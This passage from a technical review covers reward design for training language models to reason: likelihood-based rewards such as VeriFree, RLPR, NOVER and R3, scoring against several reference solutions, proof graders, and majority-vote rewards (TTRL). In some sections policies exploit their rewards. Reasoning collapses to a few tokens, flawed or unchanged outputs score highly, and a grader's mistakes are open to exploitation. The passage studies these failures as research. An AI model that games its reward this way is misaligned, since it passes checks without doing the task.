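Both proofs assume that only one string is correct and that the checker accepts only an exact match. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5, and after some reasoning chain the policy writes "1.6" with probability 0.8 and "8/5" with probability 0.15. A good checker would accept its answer 95% of the time, but VeriFree's reward is 0.15. The two methods then have different objectives, so the lower variance doesn't guarantee a better policy. Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would solve this, but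 Tang and colleagues point out that listing them takes a lot of work and may be impossible. They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage when a good checker is available. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on several correct forms of each answer, which helped slightly.

The main experiment compared VeriFree with training on general-verifier's verdicts. It used about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas.

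| Qwen3 base model | Before training | General-verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

VeriFree roughly matched the verifier without having to run one. The result is weaker evidence that VeriFree is better than verifiers in general. General-verifier judges complicated answers poorly, although it should do better on short ones. The comparison runs also penalized bad formatting and answers whose length differed from the reference's, so they differed in more than the source of the reward.

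### Long reference answers

VeriFree is restricted to short answers because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. The table shows this for a reference of 100 tokens.

| Probability of each token | Whole-sequence probability | Log of that probability | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00003 | −10.5 | 0.90 |
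| 0.95 | 0.006 | −5.1 | 0.95 |

A reasoning chain that raised the probability of every token in the reference answer from 0.90 to 0.95 would help a lot, but with a reference of about 100 tokens, VeriFree's reward would rise by only 0.006. With a six-token reference, the same improvement would raise the reward from 0.53 to 0.74.

Taking the log solves the problem of scale but makes the reward sensitive to single tokens. If one token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its log probability falls by 4.6, even though the policy would almost never have written that token. The average probability over 100 tokens falls by only about 0.0001.

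Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average. They also compute the same average without any reasoning, subtract it, and clip the result to between 0 and 1:

r = clip(average with reasoning − average without reasoning, 0, 1)

The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the question and the reference, since some references are easy to predict without reasoning. Under GRPO, however, subtracting the same number from every rollout in a group changes none of the advantages, as *NOVER* also notes. The advantages change only because negative differences are clipped to 0. If the score without reasoning is 0.5 and four chains score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, so training no longer distinguishes between the two chains that made the reference less probable.

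Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions. They tested it on four general benchmarks and three mathematical ones.

| Training | General average | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Matching rule | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General-verifier | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

The matching rule is the closest comparison for RLPR, because VeriFree used a different training set. RLPR beat the rule by 1.0 point here and 0.7 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but by 3.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

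In ablations on two of the benchmarks, TheoremQA and Minerva, the averaging contributed more to RLPR's scores than the subtraction and clipping did. The full method scored 55.4 on TheoremQA and 56.5 on Minerva. Without the subtraction and clipping, it scored 52.7 and 54.1. With the whole-sequence likelihood in place of the average, it scored 33.5 and 34.2, below the untrained model's 41.4 and 37.6.

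### Ranking the chains

*NOVER* uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a lower value is better. If g is the reference, |g| its length in tokens and |z| the length of the chain, the reasoning perplexity is:

P = exp(−log π(g | x, z) / (|g| · N)), where N = max(1, 1 + log |z|)

The reward then depends only on a chain's rank within its group. For questions with one correct answer, the best chain gets 1 and the rest get 0. For open-ended tasks, a group of four chains would get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, from best to worst. Ranking protects training from extreme perplexities, but the best chain gets 1 even if every chain in the group is poor.

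As a side effect of the factor N, if two chains of different lengths make the reference equally probable, the longer one has the lower perplexity and ranks higher. An "efficiency reward" works against this preference for length by giving a chain credit for each rival that is both longer and worse.

After training with this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% across seven datasets covering general reasoning, story writing, social understanding and translation. The untrained model scored 31.1%, or 34.6% when prompted to reason step by step, and supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 38.9%. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 39.4%, compared with 30.5% after supervised fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the open-ended answers, so these scores depend partly on a judge model, although training did not use one.

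Supervised fine-tuning did better than *NOVER* on FANToM, scoring 29.7% against 23.4% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Some FANToM questions have a false premise, such as those that ask for a character's opinion of a conversation the character missed. Fine-tuning can use examples to teach a model to refuse such questions, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces.

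Training was also unstable when it used only the ranking and a reward for correct formatting. Some runs produced long, garbled reasoning, while in others the reasoning shrank to little more than a keyword, such as the name of the subject. The full method avoided both failures by adding the efficiency reward, withholding all other rewards from badly formatted responses, and computing perplexity with a gradually updated copy of the policy.

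### Giving more weight to the tokens that vary

Averaging has its own weakness on long references, because most tokens are about equally probable whatever the reasoning, and they dilute the few that depend on it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, estimate that typically only 2–3% of reference tokens depend on the reasoning. In one of their examples, the model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper after reading reviewers' comments. It worked out most of the necessary changes in one chain of reasoning and gave up in another. The plain sum of log-probabilities ranked the second chain higher, mainly because the first had left out some section numbers, which made the token "2" improbable.

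The Reasoning Reflection Reward (R3) is a weighted average over the tokens of the reference answer. The weight of token j is proportional to exp(ω·σ_j), where σ_j is the standard deviation of the token's probability across the sampled chains and ω is a setting between 1 and 2. R3 also clips each probability to a middle range, so tokens that are always nearly certain or always very unlikely have no effect on the ranking.

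The weighting is fairly mild. With ω = 2, a token with a standard deviation of 0.3 gets about 1.8 times the weight of one that does not vary. If three tokens out of 100 varied that much and the rest did not vary, the three would get about 5% of the total weight instead of 3%.

The method also includes two checks. The first uses yes/no criteria that a frozen copy of the model writes for each question. Training skips a group of rollouts if no rollout meets one of the criteria, or if the chains with the highest R3 scores meet too few of them. The second check removes questions on which the chains barely change the reference's probability. Xu and colleagues tested the method on models including Qwen3-14B. The table gives win rates against the untrained model for paragraph revision and medical questions, macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that counts each label equally) for legal contracts, and accuracy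 for financial questions.

| Reward | Revision | Medicine | Contracts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with the further checks | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

The new weighting added 3.5 points on revision but only 0.3 on finance, where answers are short and leave little to dilute. On revision, the two further checks added more than the weighting did. A plain check of the final answer scored 69.0 on finance, slightly better than the full method.

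### When the reasoning disappears

The policy can also make the reference more probable by learning to predict it directly, instead of by reasoning better. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared most of these rewards on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and found that the log-probability reward almost eliminated the reasoning when answers were long. The table covers NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Chain lengths are in tokens and include about five tokens of formatting. The last three columns give the average log-probability of a reference token, and values closer to zero are better.

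| Model and data | Chain length before | Chain length after | Log-probability before | After | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | 9 | −1.287 | −1.112 | −1.113 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | 5 | −1.184 | −1.017 | −1.017 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | −1.349 | −0.940 | −0.938 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | −1.397 | −0.890 | −0.891 |

Training made the references more probable, but the gain was almost identical to that from supervised fine-tuning without reasoning. The reinforcement learning had mostly taught the policy to stop writing reasoning chains, and the supervised part of the update had raised the references' probability. Average token probability, the core of RLPR's reward, led to similarly short chains. VeriFree's reward left the proof chains at their original length but produced no learning on proofs, as expected from the arithmetic for long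 references.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues partly explain this by showing that, before training, longer chains tended to make the reference answer less probable, so the reward favoured short chains from the start. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short chains kept the reasoning longer, but the results were worse. When they trained the model to predict answers after a chain before training it with the reward, the chains stayed long, but the model still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

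On mathematics problems with short answers, by contrast, chains shrank at first under the log-probability reward and then recovered. Qwen's chains on MATH ended at 381 tokens, up from 222 before training. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it solved 56.8% of the problems after training with the log-probability reward, 56.5% with VeriFree's reward, 57.4% with the token average and 55.9% with ordinary answer checking. When it sampled its answers at random instead, its accuracy fell to 44.2% with the log-probability reward but only to 55.4% with answer checking. A log-probability reward discourages the model from ruling out any plausible answer, so random sampling picks a wrong one more often.

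The finding therefore casts doubt on gains in the probability of long references much more than on gains in mathematical accuracy. It doesn't explain VeriFree's results, since the 8-billion-parameter model's responses on MMLU-Pro grew from 613 to 776 tokens. Nor does it easily explain Xu and colleagues' result on paragraph revision, where supervised fine-tuning on the same references made the model worse. JEPO's advantage over fine-tuning on proofs conflicts with the finding more directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches, so useful reasoning about proofs may just take much more computation to learn.

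### Whether the reasoning caused the answer

A high probability for the reference answer doesn't prove that the reasoning produced it, because the policy might have assigned a similar probability without the reasoning. If it gives "6" a probability of 0.85 with no reasoning and 0.90 after a chain, the chain has added little. *RLP* (2025), which applies the idea during pretraining, builds this comparison into its reward by subtracting the next token's log-probability without a chain from its log-probability after one. The two conditions differ mainly in whether the chain is present, so a large difference is reasonable evidence that the chain influenced the prediction.

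But a high reward doesn't show that the steps are valid. Suppose a chain for the cookie problem contains "8 × 12 = 80 cookies, 80 ÷ 16 = 6". Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel out. Because the chain has just stated "6", the policy will probably give that answer a very high probability, and the reward may be as high as for a correct solution. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed chain can raise the reference's probability and that their method doesn't fully prevent this. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability of the reference answer, but more cautiously treats it as a measure of how compatible the reasoning is with producing that answer under the current policy.

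There is better evidence that the score tracks correct answers. Yu and colleagues had people mark responses to 100 questions, half of them mathematical, and measured how reliably each reward ranked correct responses above incorrect ones for the same question. The average token probability did this better than general-verifier on both halves, even when a model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the probabilities. However, the responses came from a model that had not trained on this reward, so the test is little evidence of what happens once a policy has learned to raise it. Zhou and colleagues report that, during training, MMLU-Pro accuracy and the reference answer's average probability had a correlation of 0.82. This is weaker evidence, because two quantities that both improve during training will be correlated even if the score is a poor guide to individual chains.

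The supervised part of the update trains the policy to give the reference answer after its own chains, including bad ones. A problem's reference answer can therefore become more probable on a second pass through the data even if the reasoning hasn't improved. VeriFree's weighting reduces this effect for chains that make the answer improbable, but not for a bad chain that happens to end at the right number.

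The reward also ignores the answer the policy writes. RLPR reinforces the whole response, so a chain that makes the reference answer probable earns credit even when the answer sampled after it is wrong. This is rare when the chain ends by stating a number, but less rare when the answer is a long text. In Xu and colleagues' revision task, the model trained without the yes/no criteria sometimes returned the paragraph unchanged and still received a high reward.

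## Scoring against several reference solutions

A worked solution usually shows only one way to solve a problem. In the cookie problem, the reference solution finds 8 dozen cookies, then 96 cookies, then 6 each. A chain could instead divide each batch of 24 cookies among the 16 people, which gives 1.5 per person, and multiply by four batches to get 6. This is also valid, but 1.5 doesn't appear in the reference solution, so a scorer that compares steps will give the chain a lower score.

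Valid methods all reach the same final answer, but their steps can differ, so a correct step may not match a single reference solution. The obvious remedy is to collect several reference solutions that use different methods. The scorer then needs a rule for combining the comparisons, and some rules do worse than others.

### What a single fixed route costs

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, compare each rollout with one fixed solution. Their method trains vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For each problem, it takes a solution from an existing dataset and keeps the steps that the dataset labels as correct. A program reads the result of each step in the rollout and looks for it among the reference results, in order, using each reference result at most once. The reward is:

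r = 0.10 · format + 0.25 · correct + 0.75 · correct · match · (1 + 0.15 · consistent)

Here "match" is the share of the rollout's steps that match the reference. The other terms are 0 or 1, depending on whether the program can parse the response, whether the final answer is right, and whether the last step agrees with that answer. Matching steps add nothing to the score if the final answer is wrong.

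Suppose four rollouts all solve the cookie problem, two by the reference's method and two by sharing out each batch. The first two match the reference on every step and each get a reward of 1.21. The other two match it on one of two steps and each get 0.78. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, which makes the second method less likely even though it is valid. A reward for the final answer alone would have produced no update.

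Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward, which they describe as conservative partial credit, may give valid alternative solutions incomplete credit. Training raised average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks from 50.8% to 54.4% for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 60.3% to 64.4% at 4 billion and from 66.2% to 70.6% at 8 billion. However, this training also included fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions and extra training in judging responses. The ablations removed parts of that extra training but never the step reward alone, so its contribution is unknown.

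### Combining the comparisons

A developer with several reference solutions can choose one in advance, average a chain's scores against all of them, or use the score from the best match. The developer can also show all the references to one judge or turn them into a marking scheme that lists what earns points.

The table shows hypothetical scores for the first three options. The correct chain uses the same method as reference 2. The wrong chain shares some routine steps with all three references but contains a mistake.

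| Chain | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Mean | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.7 |

The wrong chain scores higher against reference 1 alone and on the mean across references, but the correct chain scores higher when each is scored by its best match. If these were the only two rollouts in a group, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the margin, so the wrong chain's narrow lead on the mean would affect training as much as a large one.

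Taking the mean of a chain's scores against all the references is reasonable when the references are different write-ups of one method, because averaging reduces noise. When the references use different methods, a chain can usually follow only one of them, and each reference that uses another method lowers its mean. A chain that scores 1.0 against one of ten references and 0.2 against the other nine has a mean of 0.28.

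### The cost of taking the best match

Taking the best match gives a bad chain more chances to pass. If each comparison wrongly accepts 5% of bad chains and the errors are independent, a bad chain passes against at least one of n references with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one rollout passes in a group of four wrong ones.

| References | Bad chains accepted | Groups of four with a false acceptance |
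|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% |
| 3 | 14% | 46% |
| 10 | 40% | 87% |

When a chain is accepted for matching any one of several reference solutions, a single false match is enough to reinforce a wrong chain. To keep the overall false acceptance rate at 5% with ten references, each comparison could accept only about 0.5% of bad chains.

In practice, a judge's errors are not independent across references. A judge that misses a mistake when comparing a chain with one reference will probably miss it with the next, so the true increase should be smaller than in the table. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because the policy only has to exploit the judge's errors on one reference.

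Graded scores have a similar problem. If a correct chain clearly fits one reference, its best score will nearly always come from that reference, so random error has little effect on average. A wrong chain that fits three references about equally gets whichever score random error makes highest. Taking the best match therefore tends to inflate the scores of vague chains more than the scores of chains that follow a definite method.

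### Choosing a reference from the policy's own chains

Many datasets provide answers but no worked solutions. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) has the policy write several candidate reasoning chains from the question and the reference answer. A program discards badly formatted candidates, then keeps the chain after which the policy gives the reference answer the highest probability. This chain serves as the reference solution for the current round of training, and the updated policy writes new candidates for the next round.

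The program cuts each rollout into segments of equal length and scores the text up to the end of each one. Let p_i be the rollout up to the end of segment i, p_masked a masked version of the same text, and s_t the part of the chosen chain from step t onwards. The reward for segment i is:

r_i = max over t of [log π(s_t | x, p_i) − log π(s_t | x, p_masked)]

A segment scores well if the text so far makes some remaining part of the chosen chain more probable. The maximum over t allows for rollouts that are ahead of or behind the chosen chain, but it doesn't help a rollout that uses a different method. The last segment's score is instead the log-probability of the reference answer. The score for the whole rollout is a weighted average of the segment scores, with more weight on later segments.

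P2S uses this score only when every correctly formatted rollout in the group has failed. If any has succeeded, it uses the outcome reward. The step scores therefore apply to groups that would otherwise give the policy little to learn from.

Zhong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on DROP, a reading comprehension test that requires operations such as arithmetic and sorting. Accuracy in the table is the average verdict of three judge models.

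| Version | Accuracy on DROP |
|---|---|
| Full P2S | 70.7% |
| Reference chain picked at random | 66.2% |
| Equal weight for every segment | 68.0% |
| No step scores | 68.4% |

Using a randomly picked chain lowered performance by 4.5 points and left the model 2.2 points worse than with no step scores. A poor reference solution can therefore be worse than none, which is a reason to be cautious about adding references of uncertain quality.

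The policy wrote the candidate chains with the answer in view, so choosing among them by probability might favor a chain that states the answer without deriving it. On open-ended medical questions, P2S scored only slightly higher than RLPR, at 24.3% versus 22.9%, and one of the three judges rated RLPR higher. With a 3-billion-parameter model on DROP, P2S reached 77.3%, compared with 74.4% for supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

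### Allowing for different answers near one reference

Another approach keeps a single reference but tolerates some distance from it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, do this for final answers, starting from RLPR's average token probability. Let r* be that average for the reference answer after a given chain, and r_y the average for the answer the policy actually wrote. The reward is:

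Δ = max(r* − r_y, 0)

r = 0.99 · r* + 0.01 · Δ, if Δ ≤ r*/10

r = 0.99 · r*, otherwise

The policy earns a small bonus when its answer is slightly less probable than the reference, and the permitted gap widens as the reference becomes more probable. The argument is that two answers that are about equally probable after the same reasoning probably mean the same thing.

That assumption can fail. Suppose that after a chain for the cookie problem, the policy assigns a probability of 0.45 to "6" and 0.43 to "7". The gap of 0.02 is within the limit of 0.045, so writing "7" earns a bonus of 0.0002, while writing the correct "6" earns none. GRPO can magnify this difference when the rollouts otherwise score alike.

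With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3 on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for RLPR. Nearly all of this gain came from AIME 2024, where DARL scored 23.3 and RLPR 16.3. On MATH-500, DARL scored lower than RLPR, at 76.6 compared with 78.0. DARL's average lead was much larger on seven benchmarks of logic, code and writing, where it averaged 46.5 and RLPR 37.0.

The bonus probably accounts for only part of that difference. Huang and colleagues also trained without the bonus and reported results on three of the seven benchmarks. On those three, that run averaged 59.2, compared with 62.6 for the full method and 52.8 for RLPR. About two-thirds of the 9.8-point gap between the full method and RLPR must therefore come from other differences between the runs. The remaining 3.4 points are also uncertain, since raising the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the full method's average to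 60.2, and raising it to 0.10 gave 61.3.

There is better evidence that DARL does what it was designed to do. Huang and colleagues used another language model to reword the reference answers, and all 2,000 rewordings checked by hand were valid. DARL made these rewordings more probable than RLPR did. This helps with an answer such as "1.6" for 8/5, but it doesn't extend the reward to a different chain of reasoning.

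### Showing several chains together

A model given several reasoning chains at once can compare them. *ReaLM* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) puts a mix of right and wrong chains in the policy's prompt, and the policy labels each one as right or wrong before giving its own answer. GPT-4-turbo wrote ten chains for each problem, and training used a random selection of them.

A correct, well-formatted answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. If the answer is correct, the policy also gets a bonus proportional to the share of chains it labelled correctly. When wrong answers could get this bonus too, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.4% to 93.8%. The researchers suspect that the policy was improving its labels in a way that made its answers worse.

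The chance of including each chain in the prompt falls gradually from 1 to 0 during training, so the final model works without the chains. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 84.2% over four benchmarks with ordinary GRPO. Including the chains in the prompts raised the average to 86.0%, and adding the labelling bonus, which rewards the model for judging the chains, raised it by a smaller amount, to 87.1%.

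Including wrong chains also helped when the chains were gradually removed during training. Sets with 20% to 80% wrong chains led to better GSM8K scores than all-correct or all-wrong sets. With the mixed set, 3.7% of the policy's answers repeated one of GPT-4-turbo's mistakes, compared with 5.2% when training used only correct chains. But when the model still received chains at test time, its accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong chains rose.

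This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because ReaLM doesn't score a rollout by its resemblance to the chains, and many of the chains are not reference solutions. Still, the evidence suggests that a judge might benefit from seeing typical mistakes next to correct solutions.

### Grading proofs

Proofs are the hardest case, because there is often no final answer to check and valid arguments can differ from the first line onward. A grader also has to decide how much an incomplete proof is worth. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested how reference solutions and marking schemes help with grading. Human experts scored 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. Language models then graded the same proofs with different materials. The table gives each judge's mean absolute error in points,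 so lower is better.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A reference solution helped every judge, and a marking scheme helped more. Five of the six judges were less accurate with both than with the scheme alone, although for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 the difference was well within the margin of error. ProofGrader, the final system, gives o3 both the reference and the scheme and takes the median of five runs, which lowers the error to 0.93.

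Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions. Its prompt required it to list different solution routes separately, count shared steps once and award the highest total from any single route. This is a form of best match, but with explicit requirements for each route. For a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem about the roots of a polynomial, the scheme gave five points for the steps leading to a lemma and two for proving the lemma by either of two standard theorems.

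A grading scheme can still favour the solutions it was written from. The experts complained that partial credit tended to follow the official solution. In one problem, the human-written scheme gave partial credit for how strong a bound the student had proved, whereas the generated schemes split the points among the steps of the official solution. o3 had a lower error when its instructions let it credit equivalent steps (0.96) than when they were strict (1.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with strict instructions, so a weaker judge may not be able to use that freedom well.

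The comparison also favours marking schemes because the human experts had used the same ones. When o3 received the reference solution and a newly generated scheme, its error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. This was still lower than the 1.33 with the reference solution alone, but at least half of the scheme's advantage was lost.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, provide a test without this shared scheme. They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for every stage of grading:

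1. Group the reference solutions by similarity.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Break that reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide seven points among them.
5. Look for errors and contradictions with the reference, then award the points.

The judge chooses one reference before grading, so a bad proof has one chance of a high score instead of one for each reference. But if a proof uses a method that none of the references use, the judge still grades it against an unsuitable one. The table gives the mean absolute error on proofs from two sources, again on a scale of 0 to 7.

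| Method | MathArena (2025 olympiads) | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Basic marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| More points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Points for reaching equivalent intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Using only the closest reference solution barely helped on MathArena. The human scores there had a mean absolute deviation of 1.87, so giving every proof the average score would have led to a smaller error than either method without a marking scheme. Those methods could identify complete proofs but scored incomplete ones too highly. Averaging several grades from the same method didn't consistently help most versions, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. The grouping and marking schemes can also be reused for every proof of the same problem, which would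 reduce the computation needed in training.

Since GRPO only compares rollouts within a group, a judge's ranking of them matters more than its average error. The marking scheme looks less useful for ranking. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between o3's and the experts' scores for proofs of the same problem was 0.44 when o3 had neither the reference solution nor the marking scheme, 0.48 with either one, and 0.50 with both. These figures come from only three proofs per problem.

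In a separate test, ProofGrader selected one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The selected proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those selected by a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect, and 4.62 for the best available proofs. But Ma and colleagues did not train a policy with ProofGrader, and a policy could easily exploit some of its mistakes. It sometimes gave high marks to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even though their central claim was false.

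In their main experiments, neither Ma and colleagues nor Mahdavi and colleagues vary the number of reference solutions while keeping everything else the same. The experiments show that the form of the reference material given to a judge matters a great deal, but not whether ten solutions work better than three. Testing that would require giving the same judge different numbers of references for the same proofs, then counting the valid alternative proofs it rejects separately from the invalid proofs it accepts.

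## Rewarding agreement among sampled answers

Every method so far requires someone to have already solved the problem. This requirement becomes more limiting as models improve because, as Yang and colleagues note, human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty. Rewarding agreement requires only the text of the problem, so a developer could use it even on problems nobody has solved. A developer could also use it in specialised fields that lack labelled data and reliable checkers, the case that motivates *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

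Agreement is also a good guide to correctness before any training. Voting raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K by 18 points, and it still helps much newer models. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AMC 2023, an American school competition. Single answers were right 66.0% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a vote over 32 answers. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the figures were 43.9% and 62.1%. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) report that voting raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 58.9% to 76.0% on problems from a February 2026 student competition. If a model's vote is more accurate than its typical answer, training on the vote could make the typical answer as accurate as the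 vote.

The experiments all use problems with known answers, which the researchers withhold from training and use for scoring. They therefore don't show whether the method works on unsolved problems, where the vote may be less reliable.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains on the test problems themselves, without their answers:

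1. Sample N rollouts for a problem from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each.
3. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label.
4. Give each rollout that matches it a reward of 1, and the others 0.
5. Update the policy and repeat with new rollouts.

If a_i is the answer in rollout i, the pseudo-label â and the reward are:

â = the answer a that maximises Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise

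The update is ordinary GRPO, with â in place of the reference answer. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for each vote and trained on 32 of them. The table gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training separately on each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
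| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training raised accuracy above that of the initial vote. On AMC, single answers from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model were more than 20 points more accurate than the untrained model's vote over 16 answers. As the policy improves, its votes become more accurate, so later updates use better labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, so it was not just memorising answers.

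Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers. Accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with TTRL, which is the most direct evidence that majority labels can substitute for true ones.

Some of the gain probably came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to finish its responses and state an answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, it solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, less than the 32.5% it solved at the second-hardest level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many may have been cut off before reaching an answer. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points, to 39.2%.

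### When the vote is right

In the earlier four-rollout example, the majority answer is 12 and the correct answer is 15. The majority rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Rollout's answer | Advantage using the reference answer | Advantage using the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.58 | +1 |
| 12 | −0.58 | +1 |
| 15 | +1.73 | −1 |
| 9 | −0.58 | −1 |

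Only the rollout that ended at 9 moves in the right direction.

How often the vote is wrong depends on the policy's chance of solving the problem. Suppose there are two possible answers and each rollout is right with probability 0.6. A majority of three is right if all three rollouts are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
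|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Voting amplifies the policy's most common answer. More samples make the vote more likely to be right if the policy answers correctly more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong if it answers correctly less than half the time. Sampling 64 rollouts instead of four therefore reduces errors due to chance, but it cannot correct a mistake that the policy usually makes.

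When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of rollouts are right and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, a vote over many rollouts will nearly always succeed, but it will usually fail if one wrong answer reaches 35%. GPQA's four-option questions allow fewer distinct wrong answers than numerical questions do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial accuracy of 29.1% was barely better than guessing. This may be why TTRL did not help it on GPQA.

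Two models with the same average benchmark score can benefit differently from voting. If a model that scores 60% has a 60% chance of answering each problem correctly, a majority vote over many samples would solve nearly all of them. But the model might instead always solve 60% of the problems and give the same wrong answer every time on each of the rest, and then voting would change nothing.

### Correct rewards from wrong labels

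TTRL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 even though the initial vote, which supplies the pseudo-labels, was right on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. The model's early mistakes varied so much that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

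That figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model initially solved only 12.9% of the problems, so a useless reward of 0 for every rollout would have been correct about 87% of the time. GRPO can also give the few wrong rewards extra weight. Suppose that in a group of ten rollouts, one wrong answer appears twice and the other eight answers all differ, including the correct one. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but the two rollouts with the popular wrong answer get advantages of +2 each, and the correct rollout gets −0.5. The update discourages the other mistakes, but the only answer it reinforces is wrong. Most of the useful learning probably comes from problems where the vote is right and carries over to the rest.

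Repeated updates can also increase a popular wrong answer's share of the vote, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. Several groups have reported training collapse.

### Preference pairs weighted by the vote

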